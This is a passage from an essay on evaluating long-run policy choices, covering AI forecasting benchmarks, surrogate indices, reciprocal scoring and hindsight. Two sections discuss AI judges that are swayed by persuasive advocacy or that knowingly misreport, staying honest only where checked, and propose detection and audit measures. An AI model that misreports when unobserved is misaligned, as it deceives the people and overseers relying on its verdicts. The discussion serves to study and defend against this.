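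An expert forecaster then checked 100 randomly chosen answers and found four errors. The researchers therefore estimate an error rate of about 5%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The checks took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance, so a person would have needed about 325 hours for the whole set.

The agents' mistakes, though few, are worrying for long-run judgement because the agents had most trouble showing that something had not happened when the news would not have covered it. An American attack on Greenland would make headlines everywhere, so a lack of reports is good evidence that there was none. But a lack of reports is poor evidence that the US Treasury did not add five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, and the Gemini agents got that question wrong. A programme against a catastrophe succeeds by preventing events, and its smaller successes,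 such as an accident avoided because laboratories were safer, may leave no trace.

The agents also tended not to recognise when a question had no answer. The expert found that three of the 100 questions should have been cancelled, but the system had cancelled only one. On the full set, the Gemini agents alone would have cancelled none. When asked about road-safety grants announced between certain dates, they relied on a "last updated" note on the current web page, whereas Opus either recognised that it couldn't check or found archived copies. An idealised team might well conclude that there isn't enough evidence to judge a long-run action, and an AI that almost never reaches such a conclusion would be a bad substitute for the team.

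Predicting outcomes is harder, but AI has improved at it quickly. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), tested how well language models and people could predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were still raising money, and all had launched after the models' training data ended. Each model compared every project with every other in both orders, making 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers together made the same comparisons, and three investors with business degrees ranked the whole set. After fundraising closed, the researchers compared the predicted rankings with the sums raised. The human rankings had correlations of between 0.04 and 0.45 with the actual ranking, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74 and put about 79% of the pairs in the right order.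 Combining models with each other or with people did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

The forecasting tournaments cover a wider range of subjects. In February 2026 Metaculus still expected professional forecasters to stay ahead of AI until mid-2027. That projection was for standard models given a standard prompt, but developers enter more elaborate systems in Metaculus's tournaments. By the summer of 2026, as the table above shows, a team of the ten best bots was almost level with the ten professionals. Wilson notes that the professionals still did better individually, with four of them finishing above every bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse, scoring −12.08, so anyone averaging many AI judges should choose them carefully.

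Other contests have had similar results. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* explains that parity here means statistically indistinguishable, and compares the recent tournament successes to exhibition matches. The writer, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, had doubted a year earlier that language models were suited to forecasting.

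These results concern questions whose answers are known within weeks or months, and accuracy is lower for more distant events. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't about as well as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Nobody has comparable figures for forecasts 50 years ahead.

A judge of long-run actions also has to say what difference an action makes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") about a year before the article, and that the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts interviewed for the article expected gradual improvement but thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters. Even a correct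 conditional forecast can mislead. If governments fund programmes mostly where the danger is greatest, catastrophes could be more common among the governments that fund them, even though every programme reduces the risk. A judge has to separate the programme's effect from the reasons a government chose it.

The Unjournal, which commissions experts to review research in public, has run a test closer to evaluation. It asked five language models to rate papers on the scale its reviewers use, and 45 papers had ratings from both models and reviewers. The overall ratings from GPT-5 Pro, the strongest model with a full set of ratings, correlated at 0.34 with the experts' average (95% interval 0.09 to 0.59). On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the experts scored 0.55 with one another and the model scored 0.25 with their average. If anything, this comparison favoured the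 model, because an average is usually steadier than a single opinion.

GPT-5 Pro was also overconfident, at least as a predictor of the experts' ratings. It gave a range for each rating, with a stated confidence of 90%. The experts' average fell inside that range for 64% of the papers on overall quality, and for only 39% on how well the evidence supported the claims. Newer models may well do better, but The Unjournal's results for GPT-5.2 Pro cover just nine papers, too few to tell.

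This is much weaker than the Kickstarter result, but it is also a different kind of result, because on Kickstarter the money raised showed who was right. When the model and the experts disagree about a paper, nobody knows which is wrong, and on some criteria, such as openness, the experts hardly agreed with one another. Even high agreement would not have shown that the model was right, since it could have the same biases as the experts. Csaszar and colleagues make this point about an earlier study in which a language model's ratings of start-up pitches had a correlation of 0.52 with those of venture capitalists.

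The same doubt applies to the few long-range forecasts that AI has made. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked whether a new philanthropic project would halve the number of common colds by 2040. One AI system read 212 sources in five minutes, cost $8 and put the probability at 7%. A second gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The $8 forecast was affordable, but its agreement with the other two doesn't show that 7% is right, since all three may have relied on the same history of failed vaccines.

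AI may also approach a limit on forecasting accuracy that no judge can pass. In a 2010 study of sports results and cinema takings, Daniel Reeves and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6%, and Reeves suspects that most of the remaining error comes from events nobody could foresee. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep sport unpredictable, and gives odds of about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best humans. Both sides could be right about the programme. Perhaps no judge limited to the evidence of 2026 can improve on the estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe, but an AI that had stopped improving at predicting elections might still get better at checking designs.

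### Errors that the judges share

An AI that recommends the strategy and a later AI that scores it may have learned from much the same text and have the same blind spots. The judge would then approve of the mistakes the first AI was most likely to make. Repeating the question doesn't help if every run makes the same error, and it can make matters worse.

Suppose two AI judges, each right 80% of the time, both find that the programme's design doesn't work. If their errors are independent, the chance that it works falls from even to 1 in 17, and the programme scores 10/17 − 1, or about −0.4. If they are effectively copies that always err together, the second finding adds no information, and the correct score is still +1, as it was after the first. Organisers who mistook copies for independent judges would wrongly conclude that the government should not have funded the programme.

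The agents that Bosse and colleagues used show this risk. Two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with a differently prompted third on 100 or more. The researchers add that voting can't entirely remove failures that different models share. Using models from several developers should reduce the overlap, and the organisers can measure what remains by giving the judges questions with known answers and counting how often they get the same ones wrong. But a low rate of shared error on questions about regulators and elections is only modest evidence of how the judges would assess a plan for the next century.

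People share errors too. Most of Zhigang Guo's fellow demographers rejected his low estimate of Chinese fertility, and a panel drawn from them would probably have made the same mistake. A fair test compares the AI judges with the panel that would otherwise decide. The organisers can further reduce the risk of a shared error by using both, since people and AI probably make at least some different errors.

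### Assessments that persuade but are wrong

Arguments can mislead a judge as well as inform it. In a small contest sketched by Gooen, competitors rank a list of projects and defend their rankings in writing. A language model reads these submissions and produces its own ranking, and the competitor whose ranking is closest to it wins. A competitor could therefore win by writing a defence that sways the model towards a bad ranking. The danger would grow if developers trained AI systems on the verdicts, because training would reinforce whatever the judge rated highly.

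Suppose that skilful advocacy raises the chance that the judge approves a useless design from 20% to 60%, while the chance that it approves a working one stays at 80%. The judge now makes a favourable finding in 70% of cases. If people still score a favourable finding as +7 and an unfavourable one as +1, the average score will be 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 1 = +5.2 instead of +4. The correct scores would now be about +4.7 and +2.3. Over many programmes, the inflated average would be a warning, but it could also mean that the programmes were better than expected. Only independent tests of some of the designs could show which explanation was right.

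The organisers could show the judge the strategy and the evidence but not the advocacy, although many strategy documents are themselves advocacy. They also have to protect the people who read the verdict, since an AI that can write a convincing assessment of a good plan may be able to write an equally convincing one of a bad plan. Forethought recommends comparing how well an AI persuades people of true claims with how well it persuades them of anything, and cites an evaluation in which 2024 models did significantly better with true claims. That is encouraging, but the evaluators must have known which claims were true. For harder questions, Forethought suggests breaking an argument into parts that people can spot-check, and testing whether people answer related questions better or worse after talking to the AI.

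### Capability without honesty

An AI can be a very able judge and still be dishonest. Forethought distinguishes what developers can get an AI to do for their purposes from what the AI can do for its own. A very able judge might know that the design doesn't work and report that it does, because its training rewarded welcome answers or because it had aims its developers never intended. An excellent record in tournaments would not rule this out, because an AI that reports honestly on elections to protect its reputation might have nothing to lose by misreporting the value of a programme whose effects nobody will see for a century.

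Several checks would still make dishonesty harder. Evaluators could ask the AI the same question as if its answers were for different audiences and look for contradictions, or use techniques meant to detect when the AI is lying. Rival political groups could each train an AI to seek the truth and see whether the results converge. Convergence would be good evidence against a bias that one company or government had built in, but weaker evidence against a fault that every developer's training methods produce.

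Gooen generally answers doubts about testing AI judges by saying that people should be just as suspicious of human experts, most of whom, he expects, would refuse to be tested at all. This is a good reply to anyone who would defer to a well-known expert, but it is less persuasive as a reply to concerns about scale. A dishonest expert spoils a handful of verdicts, while a single AI might score thousands of strategies with the same fault in each. The organisers could limit the damage by having people re-examine a random sample of the AI's verdicts at length before anyone acts on the rest. If 5% of all the verdicts were bad, a sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one bad verdict, though the people checking would still have to recognise it.

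## Judging before the outcomes are visible

Ministers who must decide in 2026 can't wait for an AI judge to appear in 2036, so they must reach a foresight verdict themselves. Other people will want to know long before 2126 whether the ministers reached it well. How much anyone can check depends on what the ministers write down at the start.

1. They fix the options. Here these are funding the programme and keeping present policy.
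2. They fix the information cut-off and store a copy of the evidence available on that date, so that later judges don't have to reconstruct it.
3. They write down the causal path, the series of steps by which the programme is supposed to reduce the danger.
4. They give each step a probability, assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded.
5. They record the verdict, the value they place on each outcome and the dates for checking each step. They leave the record with an institution that would notice any alteration.

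Suppose the danger is that a pathogen will escape from a laboratory, and the programme pays for safer equipment. As before, a programme that works with probability *p* scores 10*p* − 1.

| Step | Probability, if earlier steps succeed | When someone can check | Score once the step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories install the equipment | 80% | 2029 | +5.25 |
| The equipment reduces leaks as planned | 75% | 2033 | +7.33 |
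| Fewer leaks cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9% | 5 in 6 | Not directly | +9 |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives the ministers' original 50%, and so a score of +4. If any step fails, the score drops to −1. By 2033 people will know whether the ministers were right about laboratories and leaks, but not whether the programme has prevented anything.

Multiplying the chances of the three steps works only if each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeed. The overall chance that the equipment will reduce leaks is 60%, which already allows for the possibility that laboratories won't install it. The overall chance that all three steps succeed is 50%. Someone who multiplied 80%, 60% and 50% would count the same doubts several times, arrive at 24% and score the programme at only +1.4. A single path can also leave out other ways the programme might help or do harm, so the ministers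 should list those too.

Some steps are more worth checking than others. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Conditional Trees*, 2024) tried to find the most useful early questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which earlier events would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would shift their forecasts, since a question's value depends on both. In the invented example, learning whether laboratories install the equipment has an 80% chance of raising the probability of success by 12.5 points and a 20% chance of lowering it by 50, an average movement of 20 points. Checking for an event that would prove the design useless, but has only a 1% chance of happening, would move the probability by about one point on average.

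Interview questions due to be answered by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. But even the best question in the comparison had only about 6% of the greatest possible value, so answering it would leave most of the uncertainty about 2100. The method also relies on eight people's predictions of how they would change their minds, and nobody yet knows whether those changes would bring them closer to the truth.

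### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

A surrogate is an early measurement used to predict a late outcome. Doctors, for example, may use tumour size to predict how long a patient will live. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine several such measurements. The method needs an experiment that shows a policy's early effects, and separate records that follow other people long enough to show the late outcome.

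Suppose an experiment finds that smaller classes raise children's mathematics scores by two points and their reading scores by three. In older records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the share of children who finish school, and each extra point in reading goes with a rise of 0.2 percentage points. The surrogate index then predicts that smaller classes will raise the share who finish school by 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 percentage points.

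The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the early measurements capture everything about the policy that affects the late outcome. Let *W* be whether a child was in a smaller class, *S* the test scores, *X* the child's background and *Y* whether the child finishes school. Surrogacy requires that

*Y* is independent of *W*, given *S* and *X*

The method relies on the assumption that, among children with the same scores and background, those from small classes are no more likely to finish school than the rest. The assumption fails if small classes also teach children to get on with others and this helps them finish school. Researchers who need the method can't test the assumption, because the experiment doesn't record who finished school and the older records don't show who was in a small class.

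The method also assumes that the experiment compares like with like, which random assignment ensures, and that the link between early and late outcomes is the same in the older records as in the experiment. Athey and colleagues call this second condition comparability.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. In Riverside, officials had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers had followed them all for nine years. Over that time the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set the late results aside and tried to predict this figure from the early ones, using records of 13,725 people in three other places to link early results to late ones.

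| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index's prediction for nine years (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 18 | 9.5 | 6.5 |

After 18 months, the index was close to the true nine-year average. The programme's effect faded, so anyone who had assumed that the early effect would last would have predicted almost twice the true benefit. The test was easier than most real uses, though, because the nine-year average includes the 18 months that the researchers had already seen.

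Because Athey and colleagues had the full data, they could also check the assumptions. With six quarters of data, surrogacy passed their test but comparability failed, because Riverside differed from the other places even before the programme began. The prediction was still good, so violating an assumption doesn't always make the result wrong. But the precision comes almost entirely from assuming surrogacy, which people normally can't test. Without that assumption, the same data would have been compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

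Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, repeated the exercise with nine long trials in poorer countries, including cash grants in Uganda, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya. The last results came between five and 20 years after treatment. On average, the index predicted little more than half the true effect, though its standard errors were about half as large as those of estimates from the late outcomes themselves. The most likely reason for the underestimate is that the surveys missed some of the ways the treatments helped. A model that predicted late outcomes well in the records was not noticeably less biased.

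Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. The index seems less reliable than that for a single decision. For the method they study most closely, the average error was −0.05 standard deviations, and individual errors varied around that average by about 0.09. If the errors were normally distributed, more than a quarter of the predictions would be too high.

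Internet companies have tested surrogates far more often, over much shorter periods. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared predictions made after 14 days with results after 63 days in 200 experiments at Netflix. The predictions and the results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, yet the predictions missed at least a fifth of the changes that the 63-day results would have supported introducing. Agreement was still high because most of the changes had no clear benefit, which made them easy to agree about. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a more favourable result. From the second month on, an index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue.

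A good early result can also be followed by a bad later one. Facebook once switched off some of its clickbait filters for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports this case, following a workshop with 26 specialists, mostly from online platforms. The specialists thought such reversals were rare and that published examples made them seem more common than they are. They still concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, even for choosing the surrogates.

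One cause of error is confounding, in which something else affects both the early and the late results. People with more free time use a website more this week and are more likely to be using it next year, so a company that looks only at past users will overestimate what it gains by increasing this week's use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that this can happen even if a policy affects late results only through early ones. A change might then raise early use and reduce later use while the index predicts that both will rise. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

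For the government's programme, the natural surrogate is the number of laboratory leaks. The government could measure the equipment's effect on leaks by supplying it to some laboratories before others and comparing them. But there are no historical data on how often a given number of leaks leads to a catastrophe costing 1,000 units, because no such catastrophe has happened. The ministers would have to estimate that link by judgement, which is why the last step in their causal path has a probability but no date. Surrogacy could also fail. If laboratories with safer equipment feel able to do more dangerous experiments, leaks might fall while the chance that a leak is catastrophic rises.

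A surrogate also captures only what its designers thought to measure. Chinese planners used the number of births as an early measure of the one-child policy, and births fell, as they intended. But that measure did not indicate that births would fail to recover when they relaxed the policy, and it did not capture the policy's coercion.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Where no surrogate is available, organisers can use reciprocal scoring, which the previous section mentioned as a fallback for when no AI judge appears. Forecasters are scored on how well they predict the answer of another skilled group. For example, two teams that can't confer might each estimate the chance that the programme works, and each would be rewarded for being close to the other's estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each team expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most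 accurate answer is the obvious one for both to give.

Reciprocal scoring suits long-run actions because it needs no outcome. Forecasters can be scored this week on an event in 2126, or on what would have happened if the government had chosen differently. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) first tested the method on questions whose outcomes could be checked. The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to an ordinary scoring rule based on what happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group.

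This is good evidence that people predicting one another still try to find the truth, at least on questions of that kind, but it is weaker evidence about the next century. The forecasters in the test could expect their colleagues to know roughly how often such events happen, because they had seen similar ones before. If both teams share a mistaken idea about the programme, they will agree on the wrong answer and score highly.

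Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using what only they know. The forecaster described earlier, who thinks the design is 70% likely to work, will score best by saying 50% if she expects the other team to say 50%. The organisers can reduce the problem by letting forecasters exchange arguments before their final predictions. If she can persuade the others, her honest answer will also score well.

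The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, combined reciprocal scoring with argument of this kind. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. They worked through four stages, and the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. On questions whose outcomes were too distant for ordinary scoring, participants also had to predict what others would say.

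After months of argument, the two groups still disagreed. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. A difference of this size could decide whether a government should act. Suppose the invented programme, if it works, removes a tenth of the existing risk, as when it cuts 10% to 9%. If the risk of catastrophe is 6%, the programme is worth 0.5 × 0.006 × 1,000 − 1 = +2. If the risk is 1%, it is worth −0.5. The programme breaks even at 2%. Reciprocal scoring within either group would produce a consistent answer, but the verdict would depend on which group the organisers chose.

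Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest using reciprocal scoring more widely, to score how revealing a question is, how much insight an explanation gives and how far a policy would reduce a risk. They argue that this would be worth the effort even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead, because so many lives may be at stake. That claim is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that reciprocal scoring can find the truth about 2100.

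### How good long-range forecasts have been

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied expert prediction since the 1980s, is one of the few people who have recorded forecasts precisely and then waited decades to score them. In 1988 and 1997 he collected forecasts of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. When he and his colleagues scored them, specialists had beaten generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where specialists had no advantage even in the short run.

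Tetlock had deliberately chosen things that change slowly. A country usually needs many years to build a bomb, and people who know its laboratories and politics can see some of the preparations. The results therefore show that forecasting skill can last for 25 years on a favourable subject, but not that it does on most subjects. They also suggest building causal paths from slow, familiar steps where possible, because ministers should have more confidence in a forecast about how long laboratories keep their equipment than in one about which government will be in power.

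The tournament of 2022 is beginning to add to this record. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, on subjects including renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so.

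So the record so far gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 1% to the experts' 6%, or the reverse. Even if one group had been much more accurate, that would have been only weak grounds for trusting its view of 2100, because a forecaster can be good at predicting how much solar power countries will install in three years and have no special insight into whether humanity will survive the century.

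The record also covers only predictions of events. Nobody has a comparable 25-year record of predicting what difference an action makes, which is what the government needs to know.

### Models that stop at a date

Testing a forecasting method on past events can immediately give it a longer track record. But a judge who already knows what happened can't easily ignore it, a problem that also affects the AI backtests described earlier. A language model trained only on text from before a given date would not know what happened afterward. For example, a model trained on newspapers, treaties and Senate debates from 1867 and earlier could assess the Alaska purchase without having read about Alaska's gold or oil.

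Researchers have started to build such models. Songrun He and fellow finance researchers trained a series of models on text ending in successive years from 1999 to 2024, to test whether news predicts share prices without later information affecting the results. A group that includes the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth has trained models on text ending at dates between 1913 and 1946.

These models are trained on less text than current ones, and the earlier the cut-off, the less text there is. A model with an 1867 cut-off may therefore misjudge the Alaska purchase because it reasons badly rather than because the evidence at the time was poor. Researchers can partly allow for this by asking the model about events shortly before and after its cut-off. If it forecasts the events of 1868 worse than people of the time did, its verdict on the purchase deserves little weight.

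Later knowledge can also get in by less obvious routes. A publisher may have added a modern introduction to an old book, or a website may give the wrong date for a document. Developers often train a model to answer questions with examples written by modern people or AI systems, and those examples may carry modern assumptions. Even an archive with no dating errors reflects hindsight to some extent, because librarians are more likely to have kept and scanned papers about matters that later proved important.

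The researchers could test for the cruder leaks by asking the model to pick the winners of 1,000 sports matches with even betting odds, all played after its cut-off. A model with no knowledge of events after the cut-off should get about 500 right, and one that got 550 right would almost certainly have learned some of the results. The test would not detect a subtler leak, such as a general impression that a certain policy had turned out badly.

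The method should work better for decisions made now. In 2126, a developer could train a far more capable model on the large amount of text from 2026 and earlier. That model would resemble the idealised team with a 2026 cut-off, although it would have no access to experiments or to anything nobody wrote down. It would still be a product of 2126 in one respect, because its developers would choose training methods knowing which ways of reasoning had proved reliable.

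### Whether there is a verdict to find

So far this section has assumed that the evidence of 2026 supports some verdict, however hard it is to find. In a series of essays from 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that it often supports none if the judge cares impartially about everyone the action might ever affect. His reason is unawareness, meaning that people have never thought of many possible consequences of their actions and understand others only in outline. He thus adds reasons that people don't know about to those in Greaves's complex cluelessness, described earlier, which people know about but can't weigh.

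He concludes that the expected value of such an action is a range. He means that the evidence doesn't favour any figure in the range over another, not that the range contains a true figure that more thought would reveal. An action is better than its alternative only if it comes out better on every reasonable way of assigning the probabilities.

Suppose the ministers realise that safer laboratories might encourage dangerous research, and that this could raise the risk of catastrophe by anything from zero to one percentage point. They can find no good reason to settle on any one figure in that range. The expected harm is then between 0 and 10 units, and the programme's value is between −6 and +4. On DiGiovanni's view, the programme is neither better than doing nothing, nor worse, nor equally good. If the two were equally good, one extra unit of benefit would make the programme better. Here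 it only moves the range to between −5 and +5, and the ministers are no better placed to choose.

The decision therefore depends on how wide the range is. If the ministers could show that the added risk is less than 0.4 points, the programme would have positive value on every assignment and they should fund it. DiGiovanni accepts that people can make such comparisons in everyday life. Someone eating a sandwich can ignore unknown dangers because they understand sandwiches and have eaten many safely. He thinks the far future is different because people understand little about what will shape it, and because they have often discovered something that made an apparently good plan look bad.

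Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give an example of this themselves. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would not have thought of hastening the scientific revolution. But they don't think the example undermines judgments made in foresight. In their view, failing to think of a possibility is much like lacking any other piece of information, and people can also set aside some probability for "something we haven't thought of".

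The first part of this reply is right about blame, since nobody should criticize a medieval bishop for neglecting the steam engine. It is less helpful to the ministers, who already know that they are probably missing something and have to decide what to do about it. Setting aside a probability for unknown possibilities doesn't tell them whether those possibilities are good or bad on average. They could look at how often similar programmes have backfired. There may be enough cases to learn from for laboratory equipment, but there are none for effects on the next thousand years.

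*The Learning Trap*, a 2026 essay, tests DiGiovanni's argument by simulation. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, designed the simulations and wrote the essay. The person who submitted it to a competition checked the code and reproduced the results.

In one simulation, each agent has 500 turns. On each turn it can try one of ten projects, about half of them harmful, or choose a safe option worth nothing. Trying a project gives the agent a rough indication of how good that project is. One agent starts with precise probabilities. Two others start with wide ranges of probabilities, so at first they can't rank any project against the safe option. When these two can't rank their options, one always chooses the safe option and the other picks at random.

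Over 300 runs, the precise agent earned about 661 on average and the random picker about 670, a difference too small to matter, so being unable to compare the projects barely hurt the random picker. The cautious agent earned nothing. It treated inaction as the default, so it never tried a project and never learned anything, which is the trap the title refers to.

DiGiovanni replied in the comments that he had never recommended inaction. In his view, impartial concern for the whole future gives people no reason to favour any option, including doing nothing, but they may have other reasons for choosing. So the result counts against a common way of applying his argument, not the argument itself.

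In a further simulation without feedback, an agent chose once between two actions with equal and opposite values, and its evidence favoured neither. Across 200,000 trials, agents that formed a precise best guess did no better than a coin toss. The essay accepts that DiGiovanni is right about such decisions.

It then argues that people don't face single decisions, because they can explore and change course. In its last model, staying at home is worth 1 unit a turn. Exploring once reveals whether an unfamiliar field is good, in which case it is worth 2 units a turn, or bad, in which case the explorer loses 50 units and goes home. Over *T* turns, a good field gains the explorer *T* units compared with staying at home. A bad one costs 51, counting the turn spent away. Exploring is therefore the better policy if the probability that the field is good exceeds

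51 / (*T* + 51)

Exploring is better when the probability is above 84% with 10 turns, or above 9% with 500. Suppose an agent can say only that the probability is between 15% and 90%. With 500 turns, exploring is better across that whole range, so the agent can choose without a more precise estimate.

The answer depends heavily on the number of turns. The threshold drops below 15% only after 289 turns, so with 250 turns the same agent can't compare the two policies. DiGiovanni objects that people don't know how long they will have to benefit from what they learn. If the agent's estimate of the average horizon could reasonably be anything from 100 to 1,000 turns, it again can't compare them. In the model, a single visit reveals everything, but he points out that discovering a new consideration is much easier than discovering every consideration that could reverse the verdict.

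The size of the possible harm matters as much. The explorer can lose only 50 units, however long the future is. If a bad field ended all future value, as a catastrophe might, exploring would gain *T* units when the field was good and lose *T* when it was bad. The threshold would then be 50% for any number of turns, and an agent with a range from 15% to 90% could never compare the policies. The essay's argument is strongest for mistakes people can recover from, but many long-run actions matter because some mistakes are permanent.

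The simulations also face the earlier charge of begging the question, because the programmer assumes that some outcomes are truly better than others. The essay answers that DiGiovanni makes the same assumption. He defines a justified preference by what an idealised version of a person would prefer, and there must be facts about the consequences for that idealised person to have preferences about. He doesn't doubt that these facts exist, only that real people can discover them.

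This answers the charge as far as the true values are concerned. The simulation without feedback had true values too, and its result supported DiGiovanni. The other two produce the opposite result because their agents learn how well they are doing. But the two sides dispute whether real people can learn this about the far future.

By 2033 the ministers can learn whether laboratories installed the equipment under the government's programme, whether leaks fell and whether researchers began to take greater risks. These observations could narrow the range for the programme's effect on this one danger, but would do little to narrow it for the effect on the whole of the future. The ministers should therefore record which effect their verdict covers. If they can't rule out an added risk of 0.4 points or more before their deadline, they should record a range instead of a figure of +4. They would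 then have to choose on other grounds, such as what they owe to the people who work in the laboratories now.

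## Judging after the outcomes are visible

By 2126 anyone can look up whether the catastrophe happened. That may seem the best possible test of the programme, but the answer should hardly change what a judge believes about it. The ministers of 2026 gave the design an even chance of working. A century with a working programme has a 91% chance of passing without a catastrophe, and a century with a useless one has a 90% chance. After a quiet century, the probability that the design works is therefore

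0.91 / (0.91 + 0.90) = 50.3%

After a catastrophe, it is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.10) = 47.4%.

The outcome matters more to a judge who asks what the programme achieved. After a catastrophe, the judge knows that the government spent its unit and prevented nothing, so the programme scores −1. After a quiet century, the judge can't tell whether the programme prevented anything. It did in one of every 181 quiet centuries, which scores +999, and the other 180 score −1, so the average is about +4.5.

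Planners who want to know whether to run the same programme against another danger of the same size need a third figure.

| What the judge knows | Chance that the design works | What the programme achieved, on average | Value of running it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the evidence of 2026 | 50% | +4 | +4 |
| There was no catastrophe | 50.3% | +4.5 | +4.0 |
| There was a catastrophe | 47.4% | −1 | +3.7 |

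After a catastrophe, the programme has achieved nothing, but it is still well worth copying. An inquiry would make a serious mistake if it treated the −1 as a reason to scrap such programmes.

### How much one outcome can teach

*Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review* on how courts should treat outcomes, measures the weight of an outcome by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the outcome if one account of the facts is true divided by the chance if the other is true. In the essay's example, a juror in a murder trial puts the chance of guilt at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and then hears testimony that is six times as likely if the defendant is guilty. The odds rise to 6 to 3, a probability of two-thirds. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. For the programme, a quiet century has a ratio of 0.91/0.90, or about 1.01, and a catastrophe has a ratio of 0.9.

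More cases would help, but researchers would need a great many. Suppose they could compare centuries with a working programme to centuries without one. They would need about 13,500 centuries in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 9% risk and a 10% risk, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm.

A judge could learn much more from the same catastrophe about the size of the danger than about whether the design works. Suppose some experts in 2026 had put the risk at 10% and others at 1%, and the ministers had thought the two groups equally likely to be right. Leaving aside the programme's small effect, a catastrophe is ten times as likely if the first group is right, so it raises the probability that they are right from 50% to 91%. A quiet century lowers it only to 48%. One outcome can thus largely settle a dispute between people who gave it very different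 chances, but people who disagree about whether the design works would have given it similar chances.

### What hindsight does reveal

Investigators can often find out how a catastrophe happened, and they may learn far more from that than from knowing only that it happened. Suppose a working design would prevent pathogens from escaping a laboratory through a faulty air filter, and that one catastrophe in ten would otherwise happen that way. If investigators trace the catastrophe to a filter that the programme supplied, they know that the design failed. If they trace it to an infected worker, the chance that the design works stays at 50%. On these figures, one catastrophe in 19 would come through a filter. A judge who doesn't know the route averages the two results, weighted by their likelihood, to get the 47.4% in the table.

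Intermediate steps also happen often enough to be counted. Suppose 40% of laboratories have a leak in a given decade, and the new equipment cuts that to 20%. Researchers would need only about 80 laboratories in each group to have the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could have the answer by the late 2030s, and waiting until 2126 to see whether a catastrophe happened would add very little.

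Later judges may also know of effects that nobody had thought to list, such as the failure of Chinese births to recover after the government relaxed the one-child policy. Anyone asking what the policy achieved, or whether another country should copy it, should count that effect in full. Someone judging the planners of 1980 has to ask whether they could have thought of it with reasonable effort, which is hard to answer fairly once the effect is widely known.

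### Outcomes as evidence about the people who decided

An outcome can sometimes help a judge work out what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, distinguish information that only the decision-maker had, information that only the judge has, and information they share. A judge who lacks some of the decision-maker's information may reasonably use the result as a clue to the quality of the decision, but a judge who has all of it can learn nothing about that quality from the result. That is why governments set up inquiries after a space shuttle explodes and not after a successful launch.

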